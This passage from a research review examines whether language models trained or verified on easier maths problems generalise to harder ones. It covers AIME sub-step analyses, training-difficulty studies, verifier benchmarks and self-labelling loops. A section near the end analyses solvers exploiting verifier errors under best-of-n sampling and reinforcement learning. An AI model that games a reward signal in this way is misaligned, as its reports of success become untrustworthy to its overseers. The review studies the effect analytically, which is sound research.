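The first hard question concerns a triangle ABC with sides AB = 5, BC = 9 and AC = 10, and the circle through its corners. The tangents to the circle at B and C meet at D, the line AD meets the circle again at P, and the solver must find the length AP. Sun, Zhou and colleagues divided a solution by coordinates into four sub-questions and supplied the correct results of the earlier steps each time. LIMO and s1.1 are public models fine-tuned on 1,000 solutions or fewer, and QwQ went through large-scale reinforcement learning:

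| Sub-question | LIMO | s1.1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Centre and radius of the circle | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Coordinates of D | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Point P and the length AP | 25% | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Product of the four | 19% | 33% | 87.5% |
| Whole problem | 12.5% | 37.5% | 75% |

The products come close to the scores on the whole problem, as they should if the steps fail independently, although eight attempts are weak evidence. For LIMO, the first three steps seldom fail and the last usually does. If all four were equally risky, each would succeed about 59% of the time. A model of compounding errors with a constant rate per step would therefore describe this problem badly, and a training set that improved only the last step would help nearly as much as one that improved all four.

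Another hard question asks for the radius of the sphere that fits inside a tetrahedron whose opposite edges are equal, with lengths √41, √80 and √89. The weak step is finding the volume, which LIMO never did in eight attempts, s1.1 did twice and QwQ did every time. How hard a step is can depend on the solver's approach. This tetrahedron fits exactly into a 4 × 5 × 8 box and has a third of the box's volume, so a solver who sees this hardly has to calculate, whereas the determinant that the sub-question suggests is laborious. LIMO did solve the whole problem once, presumably by some other route.

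For the extremely hard questions, the researchers tested R1 with hints and simpler variants. In one question, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the solver must find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The easy method is to count colourings by their number of blue corners. A suitable rotation exists for all 93 colourings with three or fewer blue corners, 22 of the 70 with four, and none with five or more, so the probability is 115/256. R1 instead counted by rotation, which requires correcting for overlaps among eight cases, and failed to reach the answer. Advising it to choose a method with less calculation did not help, but telling it to count by the arrangement of blue corners did. R1 also found the 22 colourings when the question covered only four blue corners.

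R1 could therefore carry out the steps but chose the wrong plan. In a question about how often two zigzag graphs cross, it reached 384 after some guidance, one short of the right answer, and then rejected it as too large. In a third question, about rectangles inside a regular twelve-sided figure, hints about symmetry were not enough for R1 to solve it. These three cases are better evidence of missing ideas than the row of zeros. They also suggest why more solutions in R1's style did not help, since the fine-tuned models already used much the same strategies as R1. When GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of medium-tier solutions, it rated their strategies as mostly similar or almost identical to R1's.

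### The same questions a year later

The tiers describe models from early 2025. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which covers the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025, with a score of 98.1%, compared with 74% for DeepSeek-R1. Each question was attempted eight times, so Gemini failed 9 of 480 attempts. Even if all 9 failures were on the four extremely hard questions from 2024, the model would have solved those questions in 72% of its attempts. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the exam because the scores have saturated.

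Newer models may have seen these questions during training, but results on more recent questions show the same pattern. Epoch AI compiled scores on contests held in 2025 and found that several models exceeded 95% at each difficulty level up to question 13 of the AIME. GPT-5 scored 69% on the last two questions, but Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to unreliability rather than a lack of capability, because the model solved each question at least once in four attempts. Test-makers have had to find harder problems, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Apex, a set of 12 problems from 2025 competitions that the best models of the time could not solve. How much training on a thousand solutions helps with "extremely hard" problems therefore depends heavily on the model being trained.

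### Easy against hard training problems

Three studies varied the difficulty of the training problems directly, and each used a different training method:

| | He and colleagues | Pikus and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Imitation of written solutions | GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward | Token-by-token feedback from a teacher |
| Easy problems | Parts of the hard problems | Easiest tenth of GSM8K | All of GSM8K |
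| Hard problems | Competition and entrance-exam problems | Hardest tenth of GSM8K | Hardest part of DeepMath |
| Main test | Five sets of exam problems | GSM8K | Six sets, mostly competition problems |
| Better training set | Hard, even with many wrong answers | Hard | Neither, within two points |

Problems labeled "hard" in one study would count as "easy" in another, so the three sets of results are not directly comparable. Differences in study design explain much of the remaining variation between them.

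He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, asked whether a weak supervisor should write flawed solutions to hard problems or correct solutions to easier ones. They first trained Llama-3-8B on school mathematics and the lower levels of MATH. They then fine-tuned it on either about 42,000 hard problems or about 67,000 subtasks. GPT-4o-mini had made the subtasks by cutting each hard problem and its solution into two or three pieces. In a small sample, the full solutions averaged 13 steps and the pieces averaged 6. To imitate a weak supervisor, they replaced a chosen share of the correct solutions with wrong ones.

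Training on hard problems with 90% wrong answers gave better results on several tests than training on flawless subtasks. It beat training on subtasks with 10% wrong answers by about 11 points on MATH and 17 on a set of Chinese entrance-exam questions. But the wrong solutions came from models of the GPT-4o family, which are much stronger than the model being trained. When He and colleagues checked 60 wrong solutions by hand, they found faults in only 11.7% of the steps, not counting sound steps that used a wrong number from earlier. So even with 90% wrong answers, roughly nine in ten steps in the training set were right.

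Students of weaker teachers scored much lower, even when the teachers had similar rates of wrong answers. A student trained on solutions from one version of the model Command-R, 88% of which were wrong, scored 33% on MATH. The student scored 45% when trained on solutions from GPT-4o-mini, 90% of which were wrong. Command-R's wrong solutions had errors in 40% of their steps. An older version of Command-R made errors in 63% of its steps, and training on its solutions gave worse results than training on the subtasks in four of the five tests. Training on hard problems is therefore the better choice only if the supervisor gets most of the steps right.

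In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) compared ways of choosing a tenth of the GSM8K training problems to train on. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often each model solved it in five attempts, and trained with GRPO in groups of eight. Training on the easiest tenth raised Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K by 3.5 points, while training on the hardest tenth raised it by 34.2. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, the gains were 14.9 and 37.3 points. The gains from the hardest problems are only possible if the starting scores were below about two-thirds, which is low for such models on school arithmetic, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to present the answer properly.

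The cause is mostly the vanishing reward described earlier, which occurs here when every answer in a group is correct. Each of the 1,000 training steps used one problem. Qwen3-4B could learn from only about 37 of those steps when trained on the easiest tenth of problems, compared with 341 for the hardest tenth. The gain per useful step was about a tenth of a point in both cases. For Phi-4, it was higher on the easy problems, at 0.23 points against 0.09. A model may therefore learn as much per useful step from easy problems as from hard ones, but it soon gets all the easy ones right. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker, had useful steps on 21% of the easiest problems and gained nearly as much from them as from the hardest, 36.5 points against 40.3.

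Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on the first AIME of 2025 and report that only training on the hardest subset helped. The share of questions solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 33.3% to 40%. Because the exam has 15 questions, this gain is a single question and provides almost no evidence about transfer to competition problems.

Their advice to train on the hardest problems also has a limit. The hardest tenth of GSM8K is still school arithmetic, and these models solve many of its problems in some attempts. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used GRPO to train three base models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on some of the hardest problems in DeepMath, a collection that reaches into abstract mathematics. Qwen3 reached 79% to 84% with the better training set-ups, while Llama 3.1 and Apertus stayed below 4%. Kazakov and Javat tentatively link the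 difference to pretraining, since Qwen3 had seen more than twice as much text. The weaker models may have failed every attempt at many problems, which would give GRPO little to learn from. But scores this low can have other causes, since Qwen3 itself fell to 4.7% when they changed only the number of added weights that training could adjust.

### What the training signal contains

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own attempt and a stronger teacher model grades every token of it. The grade is

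token score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

The score compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token and doesn't use the answer key. If the teacher gives a token a 60% chance where the student gave it 30%, the score is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 5% where the student gave it 20%, the score is −1.39.

The difficulty of the problems then made little difference. Students trained on GSM8K finished within two points of those trained on the hardest part of DeepMath. Both generally did slightly worse than students trained on a mixed set, but they recovered over 80% of its gain. In another comparison, problems that the teacher failed in all four attempts worked as well as those it solved every time. Even problems that the student already solved every time were useful. One student averaged 41.4% on the six tests whether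 it trained only on those problems or only on ones it always failed, although neither set would have given any signal under GRPO.

The three results are consistent if the information about hard problems comes from a different source in each training method. In imitation, it comes from the written solution. A full solution shows how to choose and join the parts of a problem, even when it contains a slip, whereas a subtask shows only how to do one part. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, it comes from the difference between the model's own successes and failures, so the best problems are those that the model sometimes solves. In distillation, it comes from the teacher's comments, and the problem serves only to prompt them. Li and colleagues found that student models also improved in mathematics when they trained on programming or science questions, which is hard to explain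 in any other way.

This also explains an apparent conflict with Hase and colleagues, who found that easy questions were the better choice once hard labels had twice as many errors. Their noisy labels were letters for multiple-choice questions, so a wrong label offered nothing useful to learn, whereas a wrong thirteen-step solution may still contain eleven correct steps.

The distillation result is weak evidence for easy-to-hard transfer in the usual sense, because the skill that the students gained on olympiad-style problems came from their teachers rather than from GSM8K. Many of the teachers had acquired it through reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. How much of it the students learned depended more on whether teacher and student had started from the same model than on the problems. When they had, the student nearly matched its teacher. Light-R1-14B, a stronger teacher that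 had started from a different model, produced a much weaker student than Polaris-7B, which had started from the same model as the student.

### Signals for problems that nobody can solve

If nobody can solve the hard problems, there are no correct solutions to imitate. *Guiding Through Complexity* suggests that flawed attempts may still help, but only if most of their steps are sound. He and colleagues could select wrong solutions because they knew the right answers, and they measured the faults by reading the solutions. A supervisor could do neither with confidence on a problem nobody can solve, and the attempts might resemble the older Command-R's more than GPT-4o's. The supervisor would also lack the flawless subtasks, which the researchers took from finished solutions. People would have to invent easier problems without knowing which parts the hard ones require.

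A right-or-wrong reward is still possible for some problems that people cannot solve. The factors of a large number, for example, are hard to find but easy to check, and a program can check a formal proof that no person could have written. Most competition-style questions, though, have an answer key because the person who set the question solved it. Even with a perfect check, the reward can vanish if the problems are too hard for the model.

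A teacher model can give feedback on any problem, because it can assign probabilities to the tokens of any attempt. But on problems the teacher can't solve, this feedback pulls the student towards a model that fails too. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one student model clearly overtook its teacher on long chains of linked problems, so the teacher's level isn't a strict limit. The strongest existing model has no better teacher, however, so its skill must have come from some other signal. All three signals remain available on the easier problems that people can still solve, so the practical choice is which of those problems to train on and how to judge work on the rest.

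## How verifiers trained on easy problems fare on harder ones

People can often follow a proof they could not have found. Sun and colleagues similarly propose in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that a verifier trained on easy problems stays useful on hard ones, even where a solver trained on the same problems does poorly, and that its judgments can replace the missing labels for hard problems. If they are right, easy supervision can improve a model beyond the point where direct training on easy problems stops helping.

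The researchers tested this by giving their models questions, worked solutions and answers from levels 1 to 3 of MATH, but only the questions from levels 4 and 5. The models were the 7-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open model for mathematics. Some of the worked solutions came from PRM800K, where GPT-4 wrote the solutions and people labelled each step as right or wrong. The rest came from MetaMath, where ChatGPT wrote the solutions and a program estimated the step labels from how often each step led to the right answer. The test set had 500 other MATH problems from all five levels. Hard problems did provide some supervision, because the researchers chose the saved version of each reinforcement learning run that was most accurate on 500 further problems, also from all five levels.

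The solvers transferred rather well on their own. With MetaMath solutions, the 34b model scored 32.2% after fine-tuning on the easy levels and 35.4% after fine-tuning on all five. The gap was 1.4 points for the 7b model, and under a point for both models with PRM800K. These scores cover the whole test set, nearly half of which is easy. On levels 4 and 5 alone, accuracy was low whatever the training set, and the 7b model did slightly better with easy training than with full training (14.9% against 13.7% with MetaMath, and 12.2% against 9.9% with PRM800K). The averages imply about 262 hard problems in the test, so these leads amount to three and six problems and could be chance, but they give little sign that solvers trained on levels 1 to 3 failed to transfer.

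### Choosing, voting and rewarding

Sun and colleagues trained two standard kinds of verifier. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and an outcome reward model (ORM) estimates whether the whole solution reaches the right answer. They also trained a combined version, which worked best with PRM800K.

In best-of-n, the simplest way to use a verifier, the solver writes n solutions and submits the one with the highest score. Weighted voting instead adds up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer and submits the answer with the largest total. One level 5 problem in the paper asks for the length of a hallway in metres, given that a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel down the hallway. The most common answer, with 139 solutions, was 36, which comes from dividing 90 by 2.5 and ignoring the units. The right answer, 10, had 99 solutions.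 The verifier's scores added up to 11.3 for the wrong answer and 23.7 for the right one, so weighted voting picked 10, whereas a plain majority vote would have picked 36. Even the solutions with the right answer scored low, averaging 0.24, but those with the wrong answer averaged only 0.08.

A verifier can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, even on hard questions without labels.

Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting with a verifier trained on easy problems consistently beat majority voting, by a wider margin on the hard levels. With 1,024 samples per problem, re-ranking brought a 34B model to 52.5% on the full test. Majority voting over 256 samples reached at most 46.4%, even after fine-tuning on all five levels. They concluded that verifiers generalise from easy to hard problems better than solvers do.

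The larger lead on hard problems is weaker support for that conclusion than it looks. On an easy problem the majority is usually right already, so even a perfect verifier has little to correct. On a hard one the right answer is more often in the minority, and a verifier of the same quality, or a somewhat worse one, can rescue it more often. A fairer measure is the share of the available improvement that the verifier captures. The paper's figures for programming problems allow this calculation. Here the 34b solver and an ORM trained only on introductory problems, and the verifier chose one program from 16:

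| Problems | One attempt | Verifier's choice | At least one of 16 right | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory (100) | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 44% |
| Interview (300) | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% | 42% |
| Competition (100) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 17% |

The share hardly changes from introductory to interview problems, which is good evidence of transfer over a moderate difficulty gap. It drops at competition level, but that figure is based on only one problem gained out of a possible six, so the drop could easily be noise.

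### What the verifier added as a reward

The reinforcement learning results point the other way. These are the 7b model's scores with PRM800K, using PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions (starting point) | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PPO on easy questions, rewarded for right answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| PPO on all questions, with the easy-trained verifier | 45.4% | 14.9% |
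| PPO on all questions, rewarded for right answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| PPO on hard questions, rewarded for right answers | 34.0% | 9.2% |

In the best run, accuracy rises by 17.2 points on the easy levels and by 2.7 on the hard ones. Low starting scores explain only part of the difference, because the gain in log odds is still about 0.75 on the easy levels and 0.23 on the hard ones. The gain on the hard levels is only seven problems, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.5 in log odds, so the true benefit there could be zero or nearly as large as on the easy levels.

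The verifier doesn't seem to account for most of those seven problems. PPO on easy questions with a simple answer check had already gained five, and adding the hard questions and the verifier together gained two more. With MetaMath, the 7b model started at 14.9% on the hard levels and its best run reached 16.0%, a gain of three problems. So the claim that an easy-trained verifier helps most on hard problems holds for re-ranking, where the verifier only has to pick from the solver's many samples, but not for training, where the solver has to get better at producing right solutions.

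Sun and colleagues declined to report recovery because training on the hard questions with their true answers left the model below its starting point, as the last two rows of the table show. With that starting point as the baseline, SGR for PPO on easy questions would be 1.9 divided by −3.0, or −63%, even though easy training did better than hard training. Vanishing reward, which a PRM can reduce by giving credit for good steps, may have limited what the model learned from the hard questions, but it would not lower the score. The fall from 12.2% to 9.2% amounts to eight of the 262 problems and could be partly chance.

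The paper therefore leaves open whether judging transfers further than solving, the comparison made in its conclusion. Testing this would require training one verifier on easy problems and another on hard ones, then comparing the verifiers' recovery with the solvers'. The closest comparison in the paper is with an earlier model whose verifier was trained on all five levels. That model scored 33.0% on the full test, against 34.0% for the best easy-supervised model. The difference is only five problems, and the two models come from projects with different training recipes.

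### Verifier scores from school problems to olympiads

Re-ranking and reinforcement learning test a verifier only indirectly, because the result also depends on the solver. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad-level problems) and Omni-MATH. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the solution as sound, and a verifier has to match their judgment.

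In one solution from the set, the goal is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°, but then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The first error is therefore in the third step. The correct answer is 360 − 208 = 152.

The score, which the paper calls F1, is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A verifier that passes everything scores zero. The first three verifiers here are PRMs, and the others are general models prompted to check each step:

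| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The verifier in the third row gives the cleanest test of transfer. It was trained on PRM800K, which consists of MATH problems, and the researchers removed any that also appeared in the test. Olympiad problems are therefore well above its training level. Its score falls by 12 points from MATH to OlympiadBench and by another 6 to Omni-MATH. Skywork's score falls by 31 points from MATH to OlympiadBench. Zheng and colleagues had used GSM8K to set Skywork's threshold for calling a step wrong. Choosing the best threshold for each dataset raised its OlympiadBench score only from 22.9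 to 27.1, so the choice of threshold probably explains little of the drop.

Nearly all of the PRM800K verifier's decline comes from missed errors. It found the first error in 53.1% of flawed solutions on GSM8K, 48.0% on MATH, 35.7% on OlympiadBench and 29.8% on Omni-MATH. Its accuracy on sound solutions fell much less, from 95.3% on GSM8K to 86.3% on Omni-MATH, partly because the solutions got longer. A sound solution has about five steps in GSM8K and nearly nine in OlympiadBench, and the verifier has to accept every step. If its rate of false alarms per step had stayed the same, its accuracy on sound OlympiadBench solutions would still have fallen to about 92%, compared with the actual 87%.

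Verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict do better on the harder sets. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares two verifiers fine-tuned from the same base models. One was a classifier that scores each step, trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K. The other learned to write out its checks from 1,000 examples, which contained about 8,000 step labels. The verifier that wrote out its checks scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench. When the researchers used both to choose among solutions, its advantage came mainly on levels 3 to 5 of MATH, where the classifier struggled. The base models had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1, so the 8,000 labels probably taught them to apply that skill to checking. As with solvers, much of the apparent transfer from easy labels may be ability the model already had.

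### Experts disagree more too

The human labels in ProcessBench also become less certain as the problems get harder. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed this often:

| Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
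|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Sound | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |

Some of the disagreement must be about where an error begins, not whether there is one. But the experts had the official solutions, which the researchers supplied after the experts reported hesitating whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves. The researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions for lack of agreement, and these presumably included many of the hardest to judge. The real decline, for both people and verifiers, is therefore probably steeper than the published figures show.

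### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key is the simplest verifier, but the ProcessBench labels show that it misses more faulty solutions as problems get harder. Among solutions that reached the right final answer, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The trend held for every model that wrote solutions. A strict grader would reject all the flagged solutions, but not all of them reached the answer by luck, because Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error.

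This affects any training that depends on final answers. In RLVR on problems like those in Omni-MATH, about half of the rewarded solutions would contain a flaw. It also affects verifiers such as Math-Shepherd, whose step labels come from final answers. These labels count a step as good if solutions that include it often reach the right answer, which can happen on hard problems even when the step is wrong. The PRM with human labels held up much better on the two olympiad sets, which fits this explanation, although it also started from a different base model.

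College-level problems show a similar rate. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts check answers to 2,500 science and mathematics questions, and about 17% of the responses reached the right answer through a faulty derivation. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base with a reward that required both a right answer and a sound derivation. Although the AIME marks only the final answer, this raised the model's score by 8.3 points on the 2024 exam and 9.1 points on the 2025 exam, compared with a reward for the answer alone. Across the verifiers they tried, a verifier's accuracy strongly predicted how much training with it helped (R² above 0.92).

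Judging derivations is harder than judging answers, even for strong models. In the mathematics part of the benchmark, GPT-5 without extended reasoning correctly judged the final answer for 88.1% of the solutions but the whole solution for only 71.1%. With extended reasoning, these figures rose to 91.1% and 86.7%. GPT-5.2, a later model, scored 86.0% on whole solutions, which was no better. Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which another model gave inconsistent verdicts, so these scores are lower than they would be on typical solutions. The verifiers also had the right answer to compare with, which would not be available for new mathematics.

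### Proofs by stronger solvers

ProcessBench uses solutions by models from 2024, nearly all of them to problems with a short final answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 step-by-step solutions by three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) to 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar contests, including the 2025 IMO. More than three-quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, mostly proofs. Experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps, and failed any step that relied on an earlier error or used a result without sufficient justification.

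Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score for finding the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on harder problems. The score of Llama-3.3-70B, prompted as a verifier, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weak verifiers accepted almost every step, including wrong ones. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones, while GPT-5 accepted 94% and caught 79%.

In a typical miss, Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier, accepted a flawed step in Claude Sonnet 4's proof for a problem from the 2024 IMO shortlist. Claude had split the proof into cases and treated the one where a number α is an odd integer plus a fraction of at least 2/3. The graders noted that it had ignored the case of an even integer plus a small fraction. The verifier had to notice this omission even though every written line may have looked fine.

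For whole solutions, where a single wrong step means failure, the published rates imply these counts. Of the 200 solutions, 42 were entirely sound:

| Verifier | Sound solutions accepted (of 42) | Flawed solutions accepted (of 158) | Share of accepted solutions that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 15 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 126 | 25% |
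| Accept everything | 42 | 158 | 21% |

The last column depends on how often the solver succeeds as well as on the verifier. Suppose GPT-5 still accepted 86% of sound solutions and 6% of flawed ones on problems so hard that only 1% of solutions were sound. Only 12% of the solutions it accepted would then be sound. So even a verifier that transfers perfectly to harder problems becomes less useful there, because there are more wrong solutions for every right one.

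Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers check their own solutions, and the models nearly always judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers need not be as strong as solvers. But the comparison favours judging. If 60% of the steps are right, a verifier that calls every step right judges 60% of them correctly, which equals the solving rate. It scores higher if the errors it catches outnumber the correct steps it rejects. The result shows that the models can find some of their own errors, which is much less demanding than judging problems they cannot solve. The verifiers' ranking by score roughly followed how well the models solve hard problems, which suggests that judging at this level requires a good deal of solving ability.

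More reasoning time helped considerably. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high increased its score on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments was barely better than a single one, probably because the quick judgments missed the same errors each time. These scores are for models from 2025.

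### Harder problems or subtler errors

From GSM8K to Hard2Verify, the problems get harder and the solvers get stronger. Both changes also occur within ProcessBench, where two models with 1.5 billion parameters wrote a third of the flawed GSM8K solutions. Zheng and colleagues dropped those models and two others from the olympiad sets because their accuracy was too low. Errors in the harder sets may therefore be more difficult to find partly because stronger models made them.

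Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Variation in Verification*. They used 15 models, ranging from a 2-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, as both solvers and verifiers. For mathematics, they drew 2,347 problems from eight datasets, from GSM8K to the AIME, and defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it in 64 attempts each. Where possible, each verifier judged four right and four wrong solutions per problem and solver, so that a low success rate could not distort the comparison.

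As the problems got harder, the verifiers recognised fewer of the right solutions, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. As the solvers got stronger, the verifiers caught far fewer of the wrong solutions and recognised slightly more of the right ones. A weak solver can therefore gain more from a verifier than a strong solver can. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions of Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, the performance gap between the two models shrank by about three-quarters.

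This conflicts with ProcessBench, where the PRM800K verifier mainly lost its ability to find errors and still passed most of the sound solutions. The stronger solvers in the olympiad sets explain some of the conflict, as do the different definitions of an error. Zhou and colleagues count a solution as right if its final answer is right. On a hard problem, many such solutions contain a faulty step, and a verifier that rejects one because of that step is marked wrong. Some of the apparent decline on harder problems may therefore come from verifiers that were stricter than the answer key. ProcessBench counts the same solutions as flawed, and they are probably among the hardest to catch because their final answers are correct.

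Results with newer verifiers also suggest that the strength of the solver matters a great deal. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, asked verifiers only whether a solution contains an error. gpt-oss-120B was right 96.2% of the time on ProcessBench, but only 75.6% of the time on their own test, which uses solutions by leading models to problems from school to undergraduate level. Few of those problems should be harder than the olympiad questions in ProcessBench, so problem difficulty can hardly explain the 20-point drop. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the subtler errors of models that reason at length. However, they built up their collection by sending experts the solutions their own verifier was least certain about, which may also have made the test harder.

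Giving verifiers the right answer made little difference on ProcessBench for most models. On the newer test, it raised nearly every verifier's accuracy at finding the first error, or recognizing that there was none, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Tests that supply the answer therefore overstate how well verifiers would do on unsolved problems, and the overstatement seems to grow as solutions get harder to judge.

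### Optimisation against the verifier

A verifier can be accurate on ordinary solutions and still fail when a solver searches for whatever it scores highly. Suppose that a solver gets a hard problem right in 2% of its attempts, and that another 1% are wrong but so persuasive that the verifier scores them above any right solution. It gives all the rest low scores. Best-of-n then succeeds only if the sample contains a right solution and no persuasive wrong one, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ − 0.97ⁿ:

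| Solutions sampled | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a right one | 2% | 24% | 38% | 8% |

Drawing more samples helps at first but eventually hurts, because the samples come to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. The effect is worse on harder problems, even if the verifier is no less accurate on them. If only 0.2% of the solver's attempts are right and the other figures stay the same, the chance of success never exceeds about 7%, however many solutions it samples.

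Weighted voting offers some protection, since wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly have to share an answer to be selected. Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting beat best-of-n, whereas earlier studies had found little difference, and they suggest that over-optimisation of a weak verifier on hard problems may be the reason. Khalifa and colleagues found a more direct sign of over-optimisation on doctoral-level physics questions. When the solver's sample grew to 32 solutions, the accuracy of the classifier's choices dropped substantially, to 8 points below that of the verifier that reasons first. However, the physics set has only 86 questions, so 8 points is about seven questions, and the classifier had been trained only on mathematics.

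Reinforcement learning should be riskier than re-ranking, because it changes the solver to produce more of what the verifier rewards. Sun and colleagues trained the 7b model with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, using the easy-trained verifier on questions from all levels. Accuracy on levels 4 and 5 fell from 14.9% to 10.7%. It still fell, to 12.2%, when they added the true answers to the hard questions, so much of the drop came from something other than the verifier's mistakes. PPO with the same verifier and questions raised accuracy to 16.0%. A cleaner test would track the verifier's average score and the true accuracy at each difficulty level throughout training. If the score kept rising while accuracy fell, the solver would be exploiting the verifier's errors, and the lowest level where this happened would show how far beyond its training problems the verifier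 can safely supply a reward.

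## Crossing a wide gap in successive training steps

A verifier that is reliable only slightly above its training level may still be enough to cross a wide gap if the model advances in small steps. The model attempts problems a little harder than those it has trained on, the verifier removes the wrong solutions, and the rest become training data for the next level. People only need to supply answers for the first level. Most of the experiments described so far trained on a fixed range of difficulty and tested a single jump to harder problems, so they don't show how far this process could go.

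### A loop that writes its own labels

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tested the loop on tasks with an exact measure of difficulty. They mostly used a model with only 14 million parameters, which they trained from scratch. In the simplest task, the model adds two numbers written backwards, with the units first, so that it can carry as it goes. The loop has four steps:

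1. The model trains on 2 million sums of up to 16 digits, with correct answers.
2. It answers 50,000 new sums with 17 digits, and nobody corrects the answers.
3. It trains on these answers together with all the earlier data. Half of the examples come from the newest batch.
4. The researchers add a digit and repeat steps 2 and 3.

After more than 80 rounds, the model could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. That leaves hard training almost nothing to add, so recovery is close to 100% at six times the original length. Harder tasks needed a filter on the model's answers:

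| Task | Largest problems with supplied answers | Largest problems solved | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units first | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | 120 characters | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | About 75 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | Length and vote |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Vote |

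Both filters work without the correct answers. Most wrong answers are too short because the model leaves out digits or steps, so the length filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. For the vote, the researchers trained several copies of the model from different random starting points. In multiplication, they kept an answer only if at least four of five copies agreed on it.

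Copies trained on products of up to 5 × 5 digits got an average of 31% of 5 × 6 products right, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. The vote must also reject more than half of the problems, because with an average of 31%, four or more copies can be right together on at most 39% of them. This matters little when a program can generate new problems, but it would be a serious loss with contest questions.

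After seven rounds, accuracy on 6 × 6 products was only 13.7% without a filter but nearly perfect with both filters. Going straight from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 gave poor results, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time. The model could manage larger steps later on, and a faster schedule reached 10 × 10 in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, they used the model's true accuracy to decide how far each step in their faster schedules could go, which a supervisor without the answers could not do.

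### How label errors build up

Without a good filter, the model learns some of its own mistakes and then makes new ones on the longer problems. Lee and colleagues call the resulting collapse an error avalanche. A small invented example shows how it develops. Suppose that 1% of the model's answers are wrong in the first round, and that in each later round

share of wrong answers = 1% + 1.4 × (share of wrong labels in the previous training batch)

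The 1% represents new mistakes, and the factor of 1.4 means that old mistakes spread when the model moves up a level. One filter removes 80% of the wrong answers in every round. Another also starts at 80% but becomes 10 percentage points less effective each round, until it removes none. Neither ever rejects a right answer. These are the shares of wrong answers before filtering:

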